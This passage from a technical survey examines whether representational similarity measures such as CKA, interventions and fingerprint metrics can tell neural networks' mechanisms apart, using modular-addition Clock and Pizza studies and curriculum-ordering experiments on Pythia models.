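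Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and has 1,024 hidden neurons. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. They found other changes that preserve the output exactly for any input, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections. Several of these made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as in the linear case.

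Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks limit such differences. They consider two networks whose activations at two adjacent layers match exactly after a linear map and a shift. They prove that the neurons in the earlier layer must match one to one if the task uses the nonlinearity of every neuron in that layer. For minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, a match at the last layer also implies matches at earlier layers.

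The guarantee weakens when a network has spare neurons. If the task requires only 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, the theorem guarantees matches for only a tenth of the layer. Matched neurons can also differ in scale if they are ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. But CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.10, even though every neuron still has an exact counterpart up to scale.

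### Moving the score without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, lower CKA by moving some of the points in a representation. They copy a layer's activations, keep a subset S of the inputs where it is, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

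ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √γ

where ρ is the share of inputs in S (at most one half), x is the activation vector of an input, and γ is the effective dimension of the original activations.

CKA ignores a shift of the whole cloud of points, so moving all points but one is equivalent to moving that one point the other way. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, CKA between the original and the copy approaches 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, as the outlier moves farther away. The score falls this low because the outlier comes to account for almost all of the copy's variance, even though the other 9,999 points haven't moved relative to one another.

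If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction in which a representation shifts, the layer's output does not change. A shift can also leave the classification unchanged by moving a class parallel to the boundaries between classes or away from them.

Davari and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two representations are, on a nine-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and fitted linear boundaries that classified about 91% of them correctly. Then they shifted the activations of one class without crossing the boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to 0, but the same boundaries still classified more than 90% of the images correctly. Shifting a single image's activations also lowered CKA, but only after a much larger shift.

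They also trained the network towards chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look different. They could also make the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree. In the version with similar layers, training had moved the representations of a group of images from one class far away in a single direction, much as in the theorem, although no term in the objective specified this.

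High CKA scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one with random weights. CKA between their early layers was high, but their filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on the activations confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

Nobody comparing curricula deliberately manipulates CKA, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these shifts may not arise in many applications. But outliers do occur in ordinary training. They cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs made many layers of large networks look alike. A simple check is to recompute CKA without the inputs that produce the largest activations. If the score changes from 0.3 to 0.9, the original score mostly reflected those few inputs.

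### Features learned early take up more variance

Ordinary training can also give features very unequal variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both features perfectly on new inputs.

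*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before a network's output, an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and a hard one only about 5%. The network still used both features. Pushing the activations along the direction for one feature could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push because it took up less variance.

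Learning order explains part of the gap. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the many ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two digits is 1 by checking that at least one is and that not both are, or by checking each of the two cases separately. These methods produce different intermediate activations, and looking only for the final feature can miss them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every combination of the four digits. With this measure, the gap disappeared when they had trained the hard feature first.

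Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The general pattern had exceptions. Shape took up the most variance in residual networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, although they learned it most slowly.

These biases affect comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA, correlates the similarities between inputs in one network with those in another. By this measure, two networks that each computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones.

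### What this means for changes in data order

Suppose two networks encode the same uncorrelated features, each along its own direction. Feature i has variance aᵢ in the first network and bᵢ in the second. Then

CKA = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Let a shuffled run give an easy feature a variance of 10 and a hard feature a variance of 1. A curriculum that teaches the hard feature first gives both a variance of 1. The two networks then have a CKA of

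(10 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √(101 × 2) ≈ 0.77

Both networks contain both features, and suitable output weights can make their answers identical. Mean CCA between them is 1 because it ignores how much each feature varies. Changing when a feature is learned can therefore lower CKA without changing what the network computes.

Comparing the curriculum run with earlier checkpoints of the shuffled run wouldn't fix this. If the easy feature has at least ten times the variance of the hard one throughout the shuffled run, no checkpoint will score above 0.77. The mismatch would make the networks appear to use different mechanisms, although they differ only in how strongly they represent each feature.

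Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, found a mismatch between representations and behaviour in pairs of small image classifiers. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits.

In 16 of 20 pairs, there was a checkpoint where both networks had at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 points of each other. At those checkpoints, 1 − CKA, a measure of how much their representations differ, averaged 0.139 over two layers. In a longer experiment with five pairs, this average rose from 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates to 0.190 after 50,000, so further training did not remove the difference.

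The two representations contained almost the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on them with 500 examples per digit, the average difference in accuracy was 0.09 points. With 50 examples it was 0.58 points, so the order of training had some effect on how easily a classifier could learn from the representations.

This is consistent with the networks having the same features at different strengths, but it doesn't prove it. At the matched checkpoints, the paired networks gave different answers to 3.1% of images, so they had not learned exactly the same function. The 0.139 also needs a baseline. If two networks trained in the same order from different seeds differ by 0.2, the effect of order is small by comparison.

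### Recovering a known architecture

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether similarity scores can pick out a network's architecture when the correct answer is known. Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and take the best match as evidence about how the brain works. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network and included the correct architecture among six candidates. In all but one case, the matching candidate had the same architecture as the target but a different seed.

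One method used linear regression to predict the target's neurons from a candidate's activations. For several layers, the wrong architecture had the highest score. In particular, the method misidentified ResNet18, which processes an image in a single pass, as CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A researcher relying on these scores would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback loops.

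CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, although some other architectures scored nearly as high. These tests sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer to imitate incomplete brain recordings. When Han and colleagues used all the neurons, the correct architecture scored highest by a clear margin.

Natural photographs and rendered objects separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise did. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with 3,000 or more in each of the other sets.

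In a harder test, Han and colleagues checked whether the scores could identify a general type of computation when the exact architecture was not among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution, with three targets. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two types for one layer of a VGG13 target, seven layers of a ResNet34 and seven layers of a large vision transformer. The details of a particular candidate could affect its score more than whether it used convolution or attention.

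A convolutional network and a transformer might follow the same broad procedure despite their different architectures. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in comparisons of training order. Two runs with the same architecture may differ less than a convolutional network and a transformer do, so a high CKA between them is weak evidence that they use the same rule.

### Baselines for chance and seed

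One fix is to compare each score with what chance would produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shuffles the inputs of one network many times and uses the resulting scores to calibrate the original score. The calibrated score is 0 if the original is no higher than a chosen upper limit for shuffled data, and a perfect match still scores 1. This corrects for the inflation that wide layers cause, but it can't fix the comparison between networks A and C, whose score is low because of real activity that C doesn't use.

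The variation between networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds is a more relevant baseline, and it can be large. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural representations across subjects, attributes 57–69% of the variance in its representational measures to the seed.

Two networks can compute different things even when their similarity score is within the normal range for networks that differ only in seed. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on several hard features with networks trained on several easy ones. The easy-feature networks couldn't do the hard tasks, but they matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. The baseline similarity between seeds was low because different seeds represented the hard features in different ways.

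Other researchers suggest measuring how individual neurons respond as well as how a whole layer arranges its inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) groups neurons by their response profiles and compares these groupings between systems. It finds that networks can match on CKA, RSA and decoding accuracy even when their neurons are organised differently. The paper doesn't claim that this method identifies the causal circuits, which requires an intervention.

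### Intervening on activations

Intervening on a network means changing part of its activity and measuring the effect on its output. In the small example, changing the second hidden neuron has no effect on C's output but changes D's, even though their hidden layers are identical. Changing the first neuron affects A and C in the same way. Interventions therefore group C with A, whereas CKA grouped it with D.

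Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this to pairs of trained networks. The method learns a matrix for each network, a rotation with an overall scale, that separates the dimensions that affect behaviour from the rest. It then replaces the relevant part of one network's activity with the corresponding part from the other:

new h₂ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − D)Q₂h₂ + DQ₁h₁]

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two networks' activations on different inputs, Q₁ and Q₂ are the learned matrices, and D selects the relevant dimensions. If the networks encode the information in compatible ways, the second network should behave as if it had received the transferred information. The score is how often it does so on new examples, using the lower of the results for the two directions of transfer.

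Grant tested the method on a counting task, in which a network reads between 1 and 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of responses. All the networks did this almost perfectly. Transfer worked well between different seeds of a GRU, a recurrent network that keeps a running count in its hidden state. It worked poorly between a GRU and a transformer, which recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so inserting a new count into its current state doesn't have the same effect. The two kinds of hidden state were more similar by CKA and RSA than this difference in causal role would suggest.

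This is one of the clearest cases of networks that behave the same way but use different mechanisms. Grant could interpret the failed transfer because earlier work had already shown how these transformers count. Without such knowledge, a failed transfer could also mean that the correct mapping isn't a rotation, or that the search didn't find it.

Swapping only the relevant activity is also stricter than stitching. In the GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly through a two-dimensional connection, whereas Grant's method needed about four dimensions. A stitching layer can draw on information that the first network contains but doesn't use. For example, it could feed C's activations into D and get the right output, even though C never uses x₂.

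The method also works on larger models, with less clear results. Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be either toxic or non-toxic. Activity transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But it did not transfer significantly better between two non-toxic models than between a mixed pair, so whether the groups look different depends on which same-type pair is used as the baseline.

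Researchers who use interventions also have to choose what to look for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes methods that start with a proposed algorithm and search for activations that behave like its variables. The search often tests many possible mappings between variables and activations, and one may fit by chance. Testing the chosen mapping on new interventions reduces this risk, as does running the same search on networks with random weights. To compare curriculum training with shuffled training, the researcher would also need to transfer activity between several shuffled runs. If those transfers succeed but transfers to and from the curriculum runs fail at every matched checkpoint, a difference in feature strength is a much less likely explanation for the failures. This is because the method can select a feature even when it accounts for little of the variance in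 activity.

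## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Researchers understand small networks that do modular addition even better than they understand Grant's counting networks, and have formulas for single neurons. They still disagree about whether the modular addition networks learn two algorithms or one.

### Numbers on a circle

To add two numbers a and b modulo p, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by p. A clock face works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Most of the experiments below use p = 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order. It computes a score called a logit for each possible answer c and picks the c with the highest logit.

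Training gives each number an embedding, a list of values that represents it inside the network. In many trained networks, the embeddings form circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p:

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa))

With k = 1, the numbers are in order around the circle, like the hours on a clock. With k = 17 and p = 59, adding 1 moves a number 17/59 of the way around, and neighbouring numbers on the circle differ by 7, because 7 × 17 is one more than 2 × 59. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies. Researchers call this a Fourier representation, because Fourier analysis also builds functions from sines and cosines of different frequencies.

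With enough weight decay (a penalty on large weights), arranging the classes on a circle is a better solution than spreading them as far apart as possible. A common theory of classification predicts that networks will spread their K classes out this way, which takes K − 1 dimensions, or 96 for p = 97, whereas a circle takes two. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) shows that spreading the classes out improves the loss by at most a fixed amount, while the extra weight decay penalty grows in proportion to K.

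### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on 80% of the sums modulo 59. The first had standard attention, where weights that depend on the inputs control how much information passes from one position to another. In the second, they held all the attention weights constant, so the later layers worked mainly with the sum of the two embeddings. Both versions got all the held-out sums right, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two versions used different algorithms.

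They call the first algorithm Clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a similar transformer. It adds the two angles with the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then compares the result with the position of each possible answer c:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

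For the correct answer, c = a + b and the logit is cos(0) = 1, whatever a and b are. Clock requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values computed from the inputs by weights that are also computed from the inputs.

With constant attention, that route is closed. Zhong and colleagues propose that the network uses Pizza instead, which starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings:

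(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs. To double it, the network can use absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t). Writing the midpoint as (x, y), it computes

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b))

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × sin(w(a + b))

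Comparing this with the position of each answer gives

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is largest when a and b are close together on the circle.

For 10 + 3 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour covers 30°. Clock adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Pizza averages the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) to get (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. The absolute-value approximation gives 27°, which is still closest to 1. But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so Pizza's logits for 1 and 2 are 0.26 and 0.22, whereas Clock's are 1 and 0.87.

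| Sum modulo 12 | a − b | Clock, correct logit | Pizza, correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The pair 9 and 3 has the same midpoint but a different sum. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and a network needs several circles to get those sums right. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 100% with six circles but fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one. Three of the six circles had twice the frequency of the other three. Doubling the frequency moves opposite numbers such as 10 and 4 to the same point, which makes the hardest sums on the original circle the easiest on the new one.

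### Two fingerprints

Each formula suggests a measurement. Pizza's logits depend on the embeddings only through their sum, so a small change in E_a has the same effect as the same change in E_b. Gradient symmetricity tests this. For a sample of triples (a, b, c), it takes the gradient of the logit for c with respect to each embedding and averages the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

gradient symmetricity = average of sim(∂logit/∂E_a, ∂logit/∂E_b)

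For the Clock formula, the two gradients have angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs (a, b).

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logit depends on a − b. It compares the spread among pairs with the same difference d to the spread among all pairs:

distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation of correct logits with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of all correct logits)

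The score is 0 if a − b determines the correct logit and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. The Clock formula gives every pair the same correct logit, so both standard deviations are zero and the ratio is undefined. The score of a real Clock network therefore reflects how the network departs from the formula.

| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza formula | 100% | 0 |
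| Network with constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Network with standard attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Clock formula | 0% | Undefined |

The constant-attention network fits Pizza closely. The standard network is clearly different, but its gradients are more alike than the Clock formula predicts.

Zhong and colleagues also isolated three circles of the constant-attention network one at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The squared correlation between the two formulas is 8/π², or about 0.81, so the Clock formula would fit even a perfect Pizza network fairly well. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that the network was partly using Clock.

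To find where one algorithm gives way to the other, they mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention)

At a width of 128, the networks' scores showed a clear transition from Pizza-like at low α to Clock-like at high α. Wider networks needed a higher α to become Clock-like. Some networks near the transition may be hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

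After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues found an exception, a network 1,024 wide with full attention but Pizza-like scores (99.5% and 0.156). Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### A Pizza network with Clock's logits

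*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied constant-attention networks more closely. In its main example, the Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network could not use attention to multiply.

The explanation is again a doubled frequency. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and weakly to another that is twice as high. The weak response adds a term to the logits proportional to

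−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This term is positive for the correct answer just where Pizza is weakest. If its coefficient is 0.42, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, whereas Pizza's own factor ranges from 0 to 1. So the network averages the embeddings, as Pizza requires, but its corrected output looks much like Clock's. Anyone who looked only at the logits could assign the network to the wrong algorithm.

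Yip and colleagues also worked out how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron has a phase φ, which sets the angle it responds to most strongly, and it contributes to the logits with the phase 2φ. The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

In the main network, the approximation error was 3 to 5%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled and evenly spread phases in a two-layer network trained on sums modulo 23, and shows that the even spread cancels individual neurons' errors. That network adds the two inputs before its first layer, so it could not have learned Clock's multiplication there.

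### One scheme at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a problem modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 1, so 10 + 3 equals 1 modulo 12.

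The number 59 is prime, so no such split exists, but circles can provide an approximate one. On the circle of frequency 17, the numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours, and a neuron can respond to them as a group, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One circle isn't enough to identify the correct answer, because neighbouring numbers get almost the same logit. But the correct answer has different neighbours at each frequency, so only it scores high on every circle, and it gets the highest total when the network adds the logits from several circles.

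A few frequencies are enough. If m frequencies are chosen at random and each contributes cos(w(a + b − c)), the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

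The analysis assumes simple neurons. A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave of the same frequency in b before applying ReLU:

input to the neuron = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

To test the assumption, they replaced the first-layer neurons of trained networks with fitted waves of this form. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, including in networks with full attention. So these networks don't need a product of a and b in the first layer to answer correctly.

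This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because the two teams use "algorithm" differently. Zhong and colleagues mean the computation on a single circle, while McCracken and colleagues mean the strategy of the whole network and accept that the circuits carrying it out can differ a great deal.

The shared strategy is also very general. Their proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets applies, as they note, to any neuron with a wave-shaped input. Almost any network that combines several frequencies would fit the description, so it is of little use for telling two networks apart.

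### The same disc in both architectures

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, and it does contradict the earlier account. They say that networks with constant attention and networks with standard attention form the same representation on a single circle, and that Clock doesn't arise in practice.

Their theorem concerns a group of simple neurons with the same frequency. If each neuron has equal phases for a and b, so that φ_L = φ_R = φ, its input is

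(cos(wa) + cos(wb))cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))sin φ

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. Across all pairs (a, b), these points fill a disc, as Pizza predicts. If the two phases are independent, the group keeps all four coordinates of E_a and E_b, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under Clock, the points would lie on a circle, each at the angle w(a + b).

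Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs for one frequency, and the points formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with standard attention, networks without attention that added the two embeddings, and networks without attention that concatenated them.

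For a separate set of networks, with 100 seeds per design, they counted holes in the representations. Betti numbers give the number of connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that added the embeddings mostly formed discs, while the networks that concatenated them formed a torus. In later layers, the representations tended towards a circle, which corresponds to the answer. The method can miss a small hole, so it classified some rings as discs. In principle, that error could hide a Clock-like ring in the first layer, but the published Clock network showed a disc there even when examined without this method.

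The theorem alone can't rule out Clock, because it assumes simple neurons. A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, which already excludes Clock's products. The case against Clock therefore depends on evidence that the neurons in trained networks are simple. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with a single neuron doesn't always lead to a single frequency, so researchers have to check whether each network's neurons are simple.

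In networks with standard attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons also contain a wave in a + b, which Clock's multiplication would produce. They describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. The multiplication central to Clock is therefore present in these networks, but only in a minor role.

### What the fingerprints respond to

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two fingerprints, using all 59³ triples for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. Neither fingerprint always distinguished networks with constant attention from those with standard attention. The networks without attention were at the extremes of both measures. Those that added the embeddings looked like Pizza, and those that concatenated them looked like Clock.

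The table shows the distance between the groups' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. The first column compares the pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most, which reflects the neuron's phases. Distances are comparable only within a column.

| Groups compared | Neuron phases | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and standard attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
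| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Standard attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.29 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of transformer are very close in their phases and distance irrelevance, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude. They conclude the same for every other measure, but this is hard to accept for gradient symmetricity, where the distance between the two kinds is more than half the largest in the column. The two kinds were also trained with different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not account for the whole gap.

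Clock-like scores don't show that a network uses Clock. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a concatenated ReLU network can add correctly when the phases for a and b are independent, if it has enough neurons and each contributes to the logits with the phase φ_L + φ_R. Averaged over the phases, the logit depends only on a + b − c, as in the Clock formula, yet the network has no attention and never multiplies the embeddings.

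Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that both fingerprints detect only whether the phases for a and b differ. Pizza and Clock scores would then be a matter of degree. If each neuron's two phases differ by 20° in one direction or the other, the share of variance outside the disc is sin²(10°), or 3%. If the phases are independent, that share is half, and the representation is a full torus.

This explanation doesn't fit the published Clock network very well. More than 99% of the variance in the frequency examined lay in two dimensions, so its phases must have been almost equal. A network that used only the disc would then have a gradient symmetricity near 100%, but Zhong and colleagues report 33% for their Clock example. Something else probably lowers the score. Gradients measure how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings, including changes that move a number off its circle.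 In a standard transformer, such changes also alter the attention weights. The disc doesn't show this effect because it describes only the 3,481 real inputs. The small wave in a + b could also contribute.

A simpler explanation for distance irrelevance may be a doubled frequency, which Yip and colleagues showed can remove most of the dependence on a − b from a network that averages its embeddings. Replacing neurons with fitted waves, as McCracken and colleagues did, could separate the possible causes. If distance irrelevance stayed high after the replacement, the wave in a + b could not be responsible for it.

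### Degree, implementation or algorithm

Whether two of these networks have the same mechanism depends on what one compares:

| What is compared | Constant and standard attention | Added and concatenated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| Strategy of the whole network | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Disc in both | Disc and torus |
| The two fingerprints | Different on average, with overlap | Opposite extremes |

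The evidence suggests that the two kinds of attention differ in implementation rather than in algorithm, and much of the difference is a matter of degree. Both average the embeddings in the first layer, but they differ in how much attention adds to that. Networks that add the embeddings differ more clearly from networks that concatenate them, which Zhong and colleagues noticed but left for later work. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count both as versions of one solution, because the disc is a projection of the torus. Someone who defines an algorithm by its intermediate results could reasonably count two, since the torus keeps a and b separate and the disc keeps only their sum.

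Two networks with the same algorithm can still respond differently to damage and to further training. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish a network's algorithm from its circuit, the way the algorithm is spread across neurons. They trained networks without attention on sums modulo 31 and varied how training distributes the learning signal. All the networks that learned to add used the same Fourier computation. But when every neuron in the first layer received a signal of equal size, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. This number has the same formula as effective dimension, with the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights in place of the variances. The more evenly spread networks were more robust to losing neurons, while the more concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by drawing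 on neurons they had barely used.

A claim that a training change produced a different mechanism should therefore name the level of description and the part of the network where the difference lies. For example, "the standard transformer's first-layer neurons depend on a product of a and b, and removing that product makes the network fail" is specific enough to test, while "the standard transformer has a different mechanism" is not. McCracken and colleagues' replacement experiment counts against the specific version. The claim also needs a comparison with other solutions that could produce the same score, as the torus can produce the same score as Clock.

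A comparison of two networks should also state what stage of training each has reached. Zhong and colleagues tracked a network with full attention and saw a Pizza-like pattern in its logits early in training, which gradually disappeared. A network that looks like Pizza may therefore just be at an earlier stage than one that looks like Clock.

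## Two experiments that changed only the order of the training data

Two experiments from 2026 trained networks on the same examples in different orders and then examined the networks' internals. In the first, on language models, the order made modest differences that are hard to interpret. In the second, on modular addition, the order determined whether the network learned to add and left a measurable trace in the weights.

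### The same text in four orders

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia language models on 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and used the same samples in every run, so only the order differed. Random order was the baseline. For the other three orders, they gave each sample a score and sorted from low to high:

- Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the sample.
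- Word frequency is the average commonness of the words, so samples full of rare words come first.
- Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sample with 16 verbs, 8 of them different, scores 8/4 = 2.

An order that starts with rare words can still start with easy texts, because the samples with the rarest words are often code, tables and web addresses, which models predict fairly easily. All three scores correlate with the loss of trained models on the same samples (0.62 for age of acquisition, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.76 for verb variation), so all three orders run roughly from easy to hard.

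Elgaar and Amiri trained models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. At 1 billion, they compared only the random and verb-variation orders. They used three seeds per order at the two smallest sizes, 14 and 31 million.

### Five shared phases

Elgaar and Amiri used a hidden Markov model to find out whether the orders led the models through different stages. It treats a training run as always being in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has typical values for a set of measurements and probabilities of moving to the other states. Fitting the hidden Markov model means finding the values and probabilities that make the actual measurements most likely. The fitted model then assigns each checkpoint to a state.

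The measurements were 14 statistics of the weights. Nine, including norms, means and variances, describe the weights' size and spread, and the other five are based on the traces and singular values of the weight matrices. Elgaar and Amiri fitted a single model to the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders. Two statistical criteria both favoured five states, from a range of 1 to 20.

The models had the same states and transitions under all four orders. Those trained in word-frequency order spent more time in phase 2, while those trained by age of acquisition or verb variation spent more time in phase 3. Elgaar and Amiri conclude from this that curricula create no new phases.

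The shared sequence of phases is only weak evidence for a pure speed effect. The phase is a single measurement, and some time-alignment function φ will fit any single measurement that moves in one direction, whatever the models learned. A different sequence would have counted against a pure speed effect.

The analysis could also have missed a new phase, because the criteria for choosing the number of states penalise extra parameters. With one mean and one variance for each of the 14 statistics, a sixth state adds 28 parameters, plus its transition probabilities. If a phase occurs briefly in only one of the four orders, it may not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, and the model will assign those checkpoints to the most similar shared state. It would be better to fit the model to random-order runs alone, then check whether it describes a curriculum run as well as it describes a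 random-order run with a new seed.

Weight statistics can also be identical in networks that do different things. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. If both of its weight matrices are diag(1, 0), it copies the first input and ignores the second. Changing both matrices to diag(0, 1) makes it copy the second input and ignore the first, but leaves all 14 statistics the same.

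The phase result also covers only the smallest models, which have 14 million parameters. Looking for a new phase at that size is sensible because the data orders had their largest effects on small models. But larger models learn more skills, so a curriculum could rearrange more.

### Noisy gradients and a saturated output layer

Elgaar and Amiri also tracked the gradient noise scale. Every batch gives a slightly different gradient. If G is the average gradient and Σ the covariance of the batch gradients around it, then

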